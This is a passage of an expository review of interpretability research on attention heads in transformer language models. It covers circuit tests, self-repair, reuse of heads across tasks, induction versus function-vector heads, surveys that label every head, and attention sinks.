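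They therefore added a completeness test, which removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model to check that the two responded alike. The 26-head circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or a whole class of heads, and the simpler circuit did worse. But a search for the most damaging sets found some that left the logit differences of the 26-head circuit and the model 3.09 apart, nearly as much as the original logit difference. The simpler circuit did about as badly in that search. A third test, for minimality, showed that each of the 26 heads contributed at least 1% of the original logit difference in some condition.

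The circuit also predicts when the model will make mistakes. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating the correct name too should cause mistakes. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, this fell to 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

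### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads after removing all three name movers, which reduced the logit difference by only 5%. Path patching on the damaged model revealed other heads that now copied the name. Anyone judging by the ablation alone would have concluded that the name movers hardly mattered.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the same effect in more detail. Removing the name movers reduced the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29 on their prompts, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times the combined damage of removing each separately. They also removed the name movers while holding the backup heads at their normal outputs. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, which confirms that the change in the backup heads' outputs causes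 some of the recovery.

Negative heads contribute to self-repair in a different way. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) showed that when earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text, these heads attend to that occurrence and lower the token's logit. In the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers predict "Mary" and the negative heads partly cancel the prediction. Without the name movers, there is less to cancel, so the negative heads lower the logit for "Mary" by less.

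To measure each later head's share of self-repair, McDougall and colleagues compared its contribution to the logit difference before (x) and after (y) the name movers were removed. The share is the head's increase, y − x, divided by the total increase over all later heads. If a negative head goes from −2 to −1 and the total increase is 4, its share is 25%. The two negative heads in GPT-2 small together accounted for 39%.

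Most of the rest came from backup heads, which normally attend less to a name that the name movers are copying and attend to it more once the name movers are removed. McDougall and colleagues could not fully explain what triggers this change. When they removed the part of the name movers' output that directly predicts "Mary", most backup heads barely changed, so some other part of that output must control them.

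It is also unclear why self-repair happens. Wang and colleagues suggested that the cause is dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. But McDougall and colleagues found a weaker form of copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause of that part of self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual heads in several model families and measured the effect on general text. They found self-repair throughout, but it rarely restored a head's full effect. The amount varied widely between prompts, and sometimes it overcorrected. They identified two contributors besides attention heads. The final layer normalisation rescales the remaining signal when a head's output is removed, and a small set of MLP neurons that normally oppose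 that output do so less.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argued in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) that these cases have one explanation. In their view, the compensating components always oppose the other component's signal in proportion to its strength, and ablation stops this opposition by removing the signal, rather than switching on a response to damage.

They test this by varying the strength of the signal instead of deleting it. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on a matching false one, so the midpoint m is 4 and the contrast Δ is 2 − 6 = −4. If the researchers set the neuron to a value v while the model reads the true statement, the dose is λ = 2(m − v)/Δ:

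| Value of the neuron | Dose λ | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | Normal signal |
| 4 | 0 | No signal about truth |
| 2 | −1 | Signal of the false statement |
| 0 | −2 | Beyond the signal of the false statement |

In this example, zero ablation reverses and doubles the signal instead of just removing it. For a pair of statements with activations of 6 and 5, setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −11. Mean ablation gives a dose near zero on average, but the dose can also be far from zero for an individual pair. The same ablation is therefore a different intervention on each prompt, which may explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw.

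Ahmad and colleagues predict that a later component's contribution changes linearly with the dose λ. They write it as own + γλ, where own is the component's baseline and γ is how strongly it responds to the dose. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight. On a true-or-false task in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 68 of the 81 later components they examined had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the line, and all seven were counterweights.

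This is good evidence that much of self-repair is already present in the intact model. The backup heads' contribution of 0.57 before any ablation also supports this. But the line fits only for doses between 1 and −1, and three of the ten heads did not fit it. The method also needs matched pairs of prompts, so it has not explained self-repair on the general text that Rushing and Nanda used.

Researchers can account for self-repair when testing a head by looking for components that become more important once the head is removed. Gong and colleagues score each remaining head by how much the size of its ablation effect increases when the name movers are removed. On this score, a randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure fell to about 40% when they instead removed other sets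 of three heads that did similar damage, so the score depends on which heads are removed. The score was less reliable for other groups of heads. It agreed with a direct measure of repair in eleven of twelve tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

### The same heads on other tasks

If every task had its own circuit, explaining them one at a time would reveal little about the model as a whole. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether tasks share components in GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 heads. They first found all the components of the indirect-object circuit in this larger model. They then traced a second task, in which the prompt lists objects such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them, such as the pencil.

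The two circuits had 32 heads between them, and 25 of these (78%) belonged to both. In each task, early heads detect a repeated word and mover heads copy the answer, but the steps in between differ. With names, three inhibition heads steer the movers away from the wrong name, and a negative mover lowers that name's logit. With colours, three "content gatherer" heads signal to the movers which object the question is about. When Merullo and colleagues stopped the gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about what guessing among three colours would give. Doing the same to random heads in those layers had no effect.

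Merullo and colleagues used GPT-2 Medium's low accuracy on colours as a further test. The three inhibition heads were active on this task, but they spread their signal over all the colours instead of limiting it to the wrong ones. When the researchers adjusted these heads and the negative mover to behave as they do with names, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The mover heads responded as expected from the indirect-object circuit, so this part of the circuit works in much the same way on both tasks.

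However, both tasks involve choosing one of several words in the prompt and copying it, so some overlap is expected. By contrast, the circuit that completes "from the year 1732 to the year 17" in GPT-2 small shares almost no heads with the indirect-object circuit. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) finds partial reuse of heads between two tasks, but notes that both end in a yes-or-no answer, so the shared heads might weigh the evidence or only produce the answer.

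Newer models also show signs of reusing heads. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) studied 50 phenomena in which a word's translation depends on an earlier sentence, such as a pronoun whose gender depends on a noun. They tested four models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters, forcing a head to put 99% of its attention on a useful word and checking whether the model chose the right translation more often. Some heads helped with several kinds of relation between words. But how much a head normally attended to the useful word did not predict how much forcing its attention helped, so this test shows what a head could contribute more than what it usually does.

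### The same roles at other sizes and stages of training

Tigges and colleagues followed circuits through the training of Pythia models, which EleutherAI released with 154 saved checkpoints each. In models of different sizes, name-mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, about when the models learned the indirect-object task.

Individual heads sometimes lost their roles during training. In Pythia 160M, L4H6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. The main successor head, L5H9, lost its role near the end, just as L11H0 became a stronger successor head. Performance on the tasks stayed stable through such changes.

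Tigges and colleagues measured each step of the indirect-object circuit separately to check whether the method stayed the same. They divided the effect of ablating the named heads by the effect of ablating every head that could influence that step. The name movers and copy-suppression heads scored above 70% throughout training, and the earlier steps generally scored above 50%. Results were similar in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, though Pythia 160M did the task without duplicate-token heads. Copy suppression helped the Pythia models by making the wrong name less likely, whereas in GPT-2 small it makes the right name less likely.

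A role such as "name mover" is more stable than the set of heads that perform it, so a label for a particular head may no longer fit after further training. Circuits also had more components in larger models. This evidence comes from simple tasks and a single model family, and all the models were trained on the same data. Tigges and colleagues expect that there may be less consistency on harder tasks, which allow more ways to reach an answer.

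### Do induction heads drive learning from examples?

By 2024, there was strong evidence that models need induction heads to learn a task from examples in the prompt. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* tested this on Llama-3-8B. In one task, the model saw ten labelled examples and had to decide whether a sequence of four letters repeated a pair, as in "X H X H". The full model was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

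| What the ablation removed | Accuracy, 1% of heads | Accuracy, 3% of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Heads with the highest induction scores | 59.7% | 51.5% |
| Only those heads' induction attention pattern | 65.3% | 58.7% |
| Random heads from the same layers | 85.9% | 79.7% |

In 2025, Yin and Steinhardt reached a different conclusion by controlling for function-vector heads. Heads' induction and function-vector scores are correlated, so removing the top induction heads can also remove heads that carry information about the task. To avoid this, they spared the top 2% of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and did the reverse when they removed function-vector heads.

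They tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In each model, they replaced the outputs of 1% to 20% of the heads with their averages and measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in every prompt. They selected the function-vector heads using separate tasks so that the test would not unfairly favour them.

Removing induction heads without the exclusion rule did more harm than removing random heads. Applying the rule almost eliminated this extra harm in models above 1 billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy substantially even when the top induction heads were kept, and the gap between the effects of removing each type grew with model size. Replacing the heads' outputs with zero, or with those of another random head, led to the same conclusion.

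Yin and Steinhardt give three reasons why earlier studies disagreed. The most important is that the studies used different metrics. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and called this in-context learning. On this measure, removing induction heads does more damage than removing function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrows in larger ones. So induction heads help models use a long text, but this is a different ability from learning a task from ten examples. The second reason is that the two kinds of head are correlated. The third is that earlier work often used small models, and in the smallest of the 12 models, the two kinds matter about equally.

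The Llama-3-8B experiment also measured accuracy on prompts with examples, so the metric can't explain its results, but the correlation might. The experiment did not spare function-vector heads, and blocking the induction pattern would not have separated the two kinds of head, because both attend to much the same places in a list of examples. The tasks also differ, since spotting repeated letters may need literal matching more than finding antonyms does. Repeating the letter task with function-vector heads spared would show which explanation is right.

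The correlation may have arisen during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores that later declined, while no induction head began as a function-vector head. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the simpler mechanism helps the model learn the more complex one. These heads might instead do both jobs, but that would make it hard to explain why removing function-vector heads with low induction scores does so much harm.

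### Finding the heads without choosing candidates first

All these experiments start with a shortlist of heads. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) instead fits a gate for every head at once. Each gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the head's output. The method keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the gates so that the model predicts the correct answers as well as possible.

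A gate near 1 is ambiguous, because it may belong to a head that the task needs or to one that makes no difference. Nam and colleagues therefore fit the gates twice from the same starting point, once with a slight pressure towards 1 (giving G⁺) and once with a slight pressure towards 0 (giving G⁻). They then sort the heads into three groups:

| Group | G⁺ | G⁻ | Score | Effect of removing the head |
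|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | G⁻ | Performance falls |
| Interfering | Low | Low | 1 − G⁺ | Performance rises |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) | Little change |

A head with gates of 0.95 and 0.05 follows the pressure in both directions, so it scores 0.90 for irrelevance and 0.05 for each of the others. When Nam and colleagues removed heads in order of their scores, performance changed as predicted in the table. Function-vector heads, which they identified separately, also tended to have high facilitation scores.

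They applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, running it ten times for each model and task. The next table shows the share of heads with a facilitating score of at least 0.5, as ranges across the four models.

| Task | Overall | In every run | In at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 25.6% | 0.7–1.5% | 67.9–72.8% |
| Common sense | 27.4% | 3.0–18.7% | 56.6–75.4% |
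| Mathematics | 52.6% | 18.3–38.3% | 74.4–81.1% |

On syntax, about a quarter of the heads were enough in any one run, but almost none were needed in every run. Different sets of heads can evidently produce the same behaviour, so a circuit that passes a faithfulness test may be one of several. Mathematics used more than half the heads, and many more of them were needed in every run. Its problems require the model to read English, reason over several steps and write formulas, so they combine many of the behaviours that circuit studies examine separately. The claim that a few heads account for most of a behaviour is therefore best supported for narrow tasks.

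A variant of the method can separate parts of a task, though the gates do not show what a head computes. Nam and colleagues fitted one set of gates to preserve a model's ability to follow a written instruction while removing its ability to infer the same task from examples, and another set to do the reverse. They tested the gates on a task left out of the fitting. When that task was turning singular nouns into plurals, the gates that preserved learning from examples lowered accuracy from 98% to 92% with examples and from 98% to zero with instructions. The opposite gates were less precise, lowering accuracy to zero with examples but also to 21% with instructions. The two abilities rely on partly different heads, though how cleanly they separate depends on the task.

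## Labelling every head in a model

Circuit studies describe the heads that a particular task relies on. To find out how many of a model's heads they can describe, researchers have to examine all of them, including those not linked to any known task. Three surveys have done this. One looked at the features each head writes and found that about 10% of heads plausibly have a single job. Another looked at each head's weights and found that 62% of heads show some recognisable pattern. The third looked at each head's attention and found that one head in 1,024 performs almost only one operation. These figures are compatible because the surveys counted different things.

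Labelling every head is easy if the labels don't have to describe what the heads do. Nam and colleagues sorted heads by their effect on a task and classed 63.0% as irrelevant to syntax, 64.6% to common sense and 39.0% to mathematics. But 84.0% of heads helped or interfered in at least one run, so an "irrelevant" head may still have a function. The surveys below are attempts to identify that function.

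### Reading the features that each head writes

GPT-2 small has 144 heads, few enough for a person to inspect one by one. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues did this in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), using one SAE for each of the model's 12 layers. They trained each SAE on the concatenated outputs of its layer's 12 heads.

Each feature is a direction in the long vector, so it consists of 12 slices, one for each head. The length of a slice indicates how strongly that head writes the feature. Head k's share of feature i is

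h(i, k) = ‖d(i, k)‖ / Σⱼ ‖d(i, j)‖

where d(i, k) is the head's slice and the sum runs over all the heads in the layer. If one head's slice has length 6 and the other 11 slices each have length 0.5, that head's share is 6 / 11.5, or 0.52. An even split would give each head 0.08.

For every head, an annotator took the ten features with the highest shares, read the texts that activated them most strongly and looked for a common theme. In L7H9, for example, eight of the ten features responded to phrases of reasoning and justification, such as "just because" and "we believe". All ten features of L8H1 involved copying a preposition, such as "with" or "from", from earlier in the text. Heads in the first few layers mostly wrote features for single tokens and word pairs. The features became more abstract up to layer 9, and in the last layer they mainly concerned grammar again.

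The annotator mostly did not know which heads earlier studies had labelled, but still identified induction, previous-token, duplicate-token and successor heads, which is good evidence that the features reflect real behaviour. The annotator worked up from the first layer and noted 39 heads with surprising groups of features not seen in any head inspected earlier.

| The head's top ten features | Heads | Share of 144 |
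|---|---|---|
| All closely related | 14 | 9.7% |
| Related, with one or two exceptions | 8 | 5.6% |
| In exactly two groups | 4 | 2.8% |
| More mixed | 118 | 81.9% |

Kissane and colleagues concluded that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things. This estimate includes the eight heads that do one thing with minor exceptions. Excluding them would lower it to 85%.

It also depends on how broadly the annotator defines a job. All ten features of L5H10 track the topic of the text and raise the logits of related words. The researchers classed the head as polysemantic because some of the topics are unrelated, but they note that tracking the topic could be a single job. There is no agreed rule for when two features are similar enough to count as one.

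Unrelated features in a head's top ten suggest that it does more than one job. The researchers confirmed this for one head, L10H2, by ablating it on two unrelated tasks. Ten related features are weaker evidence that a head has only one job, because the eleventh might be unrelated, so the 14 heads that appear to have a single job are only candidates.

The ranking may also mislead. A head's share of a feature does not depend on how often the feature is active, so a rare feature that one head writes alone ranks above a common feature that it writes with other heads. The top ten features therefore show what is most distinctive about a head, which may not be what it does most often. Some heads in the indirect-object circuit had no top features that matched their role there. The researchers suggest that these heads mainly do something else, but the ranking could also explain the mismatch.

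The SAEs miss some of the layers' behaviour too. In samples of 30 features per layer, the researchers could interpret 80% on average, ranging from 60% in layer 8 to 97% in three other layers. When they replaced a layer's output with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept between 76% and 99% of the benefit it normally gets from that layer, measured against replacing the output with zeros. Anything lost in the reconstruction cannot appear in any head's list. A job that several heads share evenly is also unlikely to appear, since none of them would have a high share of the feature. The survey also leaves out the QK circuits, so it describes what heads write but not what determines where they attend.

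### Reading the weights as a table of tokens

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, developed a method called MAPS that describes a head without running the model on any text. For each head, they calculate

M = E · W_VO · U

where E is the embedding table, W_VO is the head's OV circuit and U is the unembedding matrix. M has a row for every token the head might attend to and a column for every token it might promote. The entry for "France" and "Paris" estimates how much the head would raise the logit of "Paris" if it attended fully to "France". This is the same kind of calculation as the successor score, and in most models Elhelo and Geva also pass the embeddings through the first MLP before using them.

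To test whether a head maps countries to their capitals, they collect pairs such as France and Paris, or Egypt and Cairo. They check each country's row to see whether the capital is among the highest-scoring tokens, usually the top ten. The relation score is the share of pairs that pass:

φ = (pairs whose target is among the top k tokens in the source's row) / (all pairs)

Both words must be single tokens, which leaves 32 country–capital pairs for Pythia models. The best head in Pythia 12B scores 0.97, so it has the right capital among its top tokens for 31 of the 32 countries.

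Elhelo and Geva classify a head as implementing a relation if it scores at least 15%. Random weights almost never reach this threshold, even though it seems low. Elhelo and Geva generated random matrices with the same mean and spread as the real weights in each layer and tested them on 20 relations, including antonyms, past tenses and first letters. For GPT-2 XL, 5 of the 1,200 random matrices reached 15% on at least one relation, compared with 250 of the model's 1,200 real heads. In the other five models, no random matrix did. The 20 relations are fairly simple, yet they describe at least part of what about a fifth of GPT-2 XL's heads can do.

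The scores also predict which heads matter. Elhelo and Geva removed the 75 heads in Pythia 12B with the highest country-to-capital scores by zeroing their outputs at the last token of the prompt. Accuracy on prompts like "The capital of France is" fell from 97% to zero, while accuracy on two unrelated relations barely changed. Removing 75 random heads lowered accuracy on the capital prompts only to 95%. But only 31 heads in this model pass the 15% threshold for capitals, so the experiment also removed many heads that would not have received the label.

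Results for Llama 3.1 were more mixed. Removing 118 heads from the 70-billion-parameter version lowered accuracy on capitals from 84% to 29%, but removing 154 heads labelled as mapping nouns to pronouns had no effect on the pronoun task. The analysis of the weights may have identified the wrong heads, or other components may have made up for the loss.

A list of 20 relations can't describe every head, so Elhelo and Geva also developed a version that doesn't need a list:

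1. For each token in the vocabulary, divide the length of its vector after the OV circuit by its length before. Keep the 30 tokens with the highest ratios, which are those the head affects most.
2. For each of these, list the five tokens with the highest entries in its row of M.
3. Show the lists to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and ask it to describe the clearest pattern or answer that there is none.

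In Pythia 6.9B, the lists for L16H11 linked "week" to "month", "months" to "year" and "years" to "decade", and GPT-4o described the head as extending periods of time. The lists for L22H13 linked medical terms to body parts, such as "retinal" to "eye".

Elhelo and Geva applied this procedure to all 2,224 heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, and GPT-4o described a pattern in 62% of them. The rate was 60% to 96% in the middle and upper layers, but 20% to 60% in the early and last layers. Early heads may be harder to interpret this way because they prepare information for later layers, and that information need not correspond to any word the model could output.

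The figure of 62% is probably too high. Five graduate students checked 272 of the heads, and in 80% of cases they agreed with GPT-4o about whether there was a pattern. In about 17% of cases GPT-4o described a pattern that the students could not see, and in about 3% it missed one that they could. If these rates hold for all 2,224 heads, the share with a visible pattern is closer to 47%. The students' standard was quite strict, since a pattern had to cover at least 20 of the 30 tokens. When they saw one, GPT-4o usually found it too, and fewer than 2% of its descriptions were poor.

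Finding a pattern is also much easier than describing everything the head does. The 30 tokens are less than 0.1% of a vocabulary of about 50,000, and the head may treat the rest differently. When Elhelo and Geva used their list of relations to examine heads that earlier studies had named, they found additional functions in every one.

MAPS omits the QK circuit, so it shows what a head would write if it attended to a token, but not whether it ever attends to that token. For example, L8H11, a name-copying head in GPT-2 small, scores 0.88 based on its weights, but how often it promotes the name depends on the prompt. It did so only 23% of the time in sentences of the form "This is a document about John", but 92% of the time when the prompt was a list of names, each followed by a copy of itself.

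This also means that MAPS can label a head that is almost always idle, since the head's OV weights may still contain a pattern. It may find nothing in a previous-token head, whose role depends on position and whose output may be useful only to other heads. It can't express operations on phrases, because each row and column of M stands for a single token.

### Sorting every head's attention

Oskin's November 2026 census of Mistral-7B instead records where each head attends on real text. He ran the model on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels and measured the attention of all 1,024 heads from 102,400 positions.

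Much of this attention goes to default tokens, known as attention sinks. Oskin counted as sinks the beginning-of-text token, the first 64 positions of each passage, all line breaks, and any other token that received more than 5% of a passage's attention. These tokens received 60% of all attention. Their share was highest in layer 2, at 84%, and was only 35% to 39% in layers 0 and 13.

Most heads still give some attention to tokens other than sinks at most positions. Oskin counted a head as abstaining when it put at least 90% of its attention on sinks. The median head abstained at 3.8% of positions, and a quarter of heads did so at 22.6% or more. The typical head therefore divides its attention between sinks and other tokens, rather than switching completely from one to the other.

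Oskin tested heads in layers 0 and 8. When he took the attention that a head gave to sinks and spread it evenly over the last 64 tokens, the model's predictions were worse than when he removed the head. This suggests that attending to a sink lets a head avoid writing unwanted information.

His definition of a sink is broad, however. At layer 2, the beginning-of-text token and the first line break had vectors 614 and 712 times as long as the median token's, which is typical of a sink, but later line breaks had vectors of ordinary length. The rhyming head in Claude Haiku 3.5 attends to line breaks as part of its function, and a census that excludes all line breaks would miss this. The first 64 positions also contain ordinary words that a head might usefully attend to. The 60% figure is therefore an estimate of attention to sinks and similar tokens, and some of that attention may be useful.

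Oskin sorted the remaining attention into twelve operations. Their shares, grouped here into broader categories, were:

| What the head attends to | Share of non-sink attention |
|---|---|
| The current token | 7.2% |
| The previous token | 8.1% |
| Tokens 2 to 64 back | 37.2% |
| Content words 65 or more back | 18.4% |
| Function words and punctuation 65 or more back | 17.3% |
| The token after an earlier match (induction) | 3.4% |
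| An earlier copy of the current token, or the token before it | 2.5% |
| Numbers, quotation marks, and starts of sentences or paragraphs | 5.8% |

Oskin treats the far function words as a remainder rather than as one of the twelve operations, because they seem to work much like sinks.

Induction and copying, the roles that researchers have studied most, together receive only 5.9% of non-sink attention, or about 2.4% of all attention. But a head can use induction only when the text contains something to match, and the behaviour is more widespread than the total suggests. In 107 heads, an induction target received at least three times the attention that the head normally gives to tokens at that distance. Nearly all of these heads attended more strongly after longer matches, as the long-prefix induction head in GPT-2 small does. One of the strongest, L18H0, gave about half of its non-sink attention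 to induction targets.

For each head, Oskin then found the operation that received the most attention. For the median head, this operation accounted for 23% of non-sink attention. He classed one head as near-pure, 18 as mixed and the other 1,005 as diffuse.

These numbers depend heavily on the categories. A head that reads the last 50 tokens evenly has a fairly simple pattern, but its attention is split among five operations in the census, so it counts as diffuse. When Oskin merged the twelve operations into four families, 191 heads read almost only nearby tokens, 159 mixed two families, and 674 mixed local reading with attention to content and function words further back. Nearly a fifth of the heads therefore attend to a single kind of target under the four families, compared with one head under the twelve operations.

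Oskin also tested whether knowing where heads attend helps predict the model's next token. He compared a simple forecast based on word counts with the model's top prediction, and measured how much a rule based on a group of heads improved the match. For heads that attended to the current token, the previous token or tokens 9 to 16 back, the improvement was at most 0.08 percentage points. These heads may still be important, because they can gather information that later layers need.

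A group of 16 heads that read distant content did much better. Oskin looked at which earlier occurrence of the current token they attended to, and predicted that the token that had followed it would come next. This improved the match by about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 for a rule that always chose the latest occurrence. Which occurrence the heads attended to evidently depended on more than recency. When he repeated the selection using the other half of the novels, 13 of the 16 heads were the same, all in layers 15 to 22. He did not ablate these heads, so the results don't show how much the model depends on them.

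As a survey of roles, the census has the opposite limitation to MAPS, because it measures where heads attend but not what they write. A head that always reads the previous token would count as near-pure even if it used that token for ten unrelated purposes. The census also covers only novels, where a head that matches brackets in code or copies entries from a table would rarely perform that function.

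### Giving a mixed head one name

If most heads are mixtures, the number with a label depends on the rule for naming them. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) names each head in a small model after whichever pattern explains the most of its behaviour. A head would be called a bracket head, for example, if bracket-like pairs explained 30% of the cases in which it matters, fixed phrases explained 20%, phrases with gaps explained 10%, and the remaining 40% had no explanation. The paper supplements these labels with manual inspection of the unexplained cases.

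Oskin's census uses the same rule to label every head in Mistral-7B. It finds 490 heads that mainly read distant content, 214 previous-token heads, 208 that read 17 to 64 tokens back, 69 that read the current token and 43 others. But for half of the heads, the label describes 23% or less of the head's non-sink attention.

A stricter rule leaves some heads unlabeled. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) labels a head only if its average attention to a target passes a threshold, which is 0.20 for the previous token and 0.30 for the first token. The ratio of attention to threshold must also be at least 1.5 times the head's ratio for any other target. A head that gives 0.28 to the previous token and 0.36 to the first passes both thresholds, with ratios of 1.4 and 1.2, but gets no label because the first ratio is only about 1.17 times the second.

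By this rule, between 35% and 63% of heads in the models tested were first-token heads. The score behind the method's "induction" label measures attention to the previous copy of the current token, which is the duplicate-token pattern rather than standard induction. A separate check found the standard induction pattern in 100 of 1,088 heads.

Balogh's attention tests on GPT-2 small leave even more heads unlabelled. He found 16 induction heads, 11 previous-token heads and three heads that detect whether a token has already appeared, with no overlap between the groups. The other 114 heads, 79% of the total, passed none of the tests. Kissane and colleagues gave all 144 heads at least a brief description, so a head that fails Balogh's tests can still be described.

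### Probes, dictionaries and directions

Other methods search every head for functions or topics chosen in advance. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Mirrors*, wrote questions that each required one of eight functions, such as retrieval, calculation or inference. They trained a classifier, called a probe, to identify the function from the heads' outputs, and scored each head by its influence on the classifier. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fewer than 7% of heads scored above their threshold.

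When Ma and colleagues suppressed the model's retrieval heads, only 8% of its answers to retrieval questions stayed roughly the same, compared with 85% when they suppressed random heads. The labels were not very specific, though. Suppressing the retrieval heads left only 33% of answers to knowledge-recall questions roughly the same, while suppressing the knowledge-recall heads left 38%. The probe is also limited to the eight functions its designers chose, so it cannot be used to find others.

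In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) rebuild each head's output from as few of the unembedding matrix's token directions as possible. On trivia questions, the main tokens for L25H14 in Mistral-7B were names of months, and those for L30H28 were numbers. The researchers also ranked heads by how well the token directions for country names alone could rebuild their outputs. Reversing the sign of the top eight heads' outputs made the model noticeably worse at questions whose answer was a country, and affected other questions less. The method can identify a head's subject matter, but not whether the head copies, recalls or suppresses the tokens it finds.

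Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, object to sorting heads into an ever-longer list of named types. They break a head's QK and OV circuits into singular vectors, which are the separate input and output directions that make up each matrix. They then generate descriptions of these directions instead of the whole head. One head can therefore have several descriptions, which cover both where it attends and what it writes. The method also lets researchers measure how similar two heads are without first naming them.

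### Why the counts differ

The three surveys would classify many heads differently even if they all examined the same model.

| What the survey counts | Result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Heads whose ten most distinctive features are all related | 14 of 144 | Jobs outside the top ten, and jobs shared between heads |
| Heads whose OV weights show GPT-4o a pattern | 62% of 2,224 | How the head chooses where to attend, and outputs that don't correspond to single tokens |
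| Heads whose attention goes almost entirely to one operation | 1 of 1,024 | What the head writes, and rules based on meaning |

Kissane and colleagues counted the preposition head in GPT-2 small as a candidate for having a single job. MAPS would probably also find a pattern in its weights that maps each preposition to itself. But prepositions occur at many distances, so a census like Oskin's would divide the head's attention between several local operations and the distant function words, and class it as diffuse. A previous-token head could get the opposite results, with nearly all its attention in one category and no visible pattern in its token table.

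A head that extends periods of time and also completes the names of diseases would count towards the 62%, because it has at least one visible pattern, but not towards the 10%, because it has two jobs. Most of a model's heads could be like this, which would explain why a high share show some pattern but only a low share have a single job.

For the same reason, the 38% of heads without a pattern in MAPS may still have a function that can be explained, and the 90% with several jobs may be explainable too. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) cites a 2024 study as reporting failed attempts to interpret more than 90% of the heads in GPT-2. If this refers to the survey by Kissane and colleagues, as seems likely, it misstates the result. The annotator in that survey could say something about every head and found that most had several jobs.

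## Telling an idle head from an unexplained one

A head without a label may do nothing, repeat the work of another head, or have a function that nobody has recognised. Only the last case leaves a gap in the explanation of the model. The two quickest checks, looking at the head's attention map and deleting the head, can both mislead. A head that seems to attend to nothing useful may still write information that later layers need, and a model can lose a working head without getting noticeably worse.

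### How a head avoids writing anything

A head's attention weights must sum to one, so when no token is relevant, the head can keep its output small by attending mostly to a token whose value vector is close to zero. Suppose a head gives 0.95 of its attention to the first token, whose value is (0, 0), and 0.05 to a word whose value is (2, 0). The weighted sum is (0.1, 0), a twentieth of what it would be if the head attended only to the word.

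Some tasks require a softmax head to use an attention sink when it is idle. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) studies a task in which a model must output the average of the tokens so far at one position, marked by a trigger token, and zero everywhere else. The paper proves that as a one-layer model's error approaches zero, its attention to the first token must approach 1 at every position without the trigger. If the head kept attending to ordinary tokens, it would have to shrink their values to zero to write nothing, which would leave it nothing to average when the trigger appeared. For deeper models, the proof guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some positions. ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't make the weights sum to one, can solve the task without a sink.

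The task resembles the behaviour of a head in Gemma 7B. Barbero and colleagues found that this head becomes active at apostrophes and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-text token.

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) explains how the sink and its small value develop together. When a head's output would make predictions worse, training shifts its attention towards tokens with small values. Once a token receives most of the attention, training shrinks its value further. Guo and colleagues derived this from a small model, then looked for it in saved checkpoints of OLMo-7B. In layer 24, the first token and the full stops soon received more than 90% of attention, and their value vectors shrank between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This measurement used a single short prompt, so it illustrates the process but is weaker evidence of how common the process is.

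If heads use sinks to abstain, they should stop once they have another way to do so. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) tested this by training 124-million-parameter models with an extra learned score in the softmax that belonged to no token. Attention to the first token fell from 6.0% to 0.5%, and the average length of its value vector, relative to those of later tokens, rose from 0.42 to 0.99.

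Sinks may also form when a head has no need to abstain. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, analysed a simplified head that could reach its target equally well with spread-out or concentrated attention. Training still drove all the attention onto one item. Their model has a single fixed target instead of varied text, so the result doesn't show how much this tendency contributes to sinks in real language models. Still, it makes a sink alone weak evidence that a head is idle.

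### Sinks that carry information

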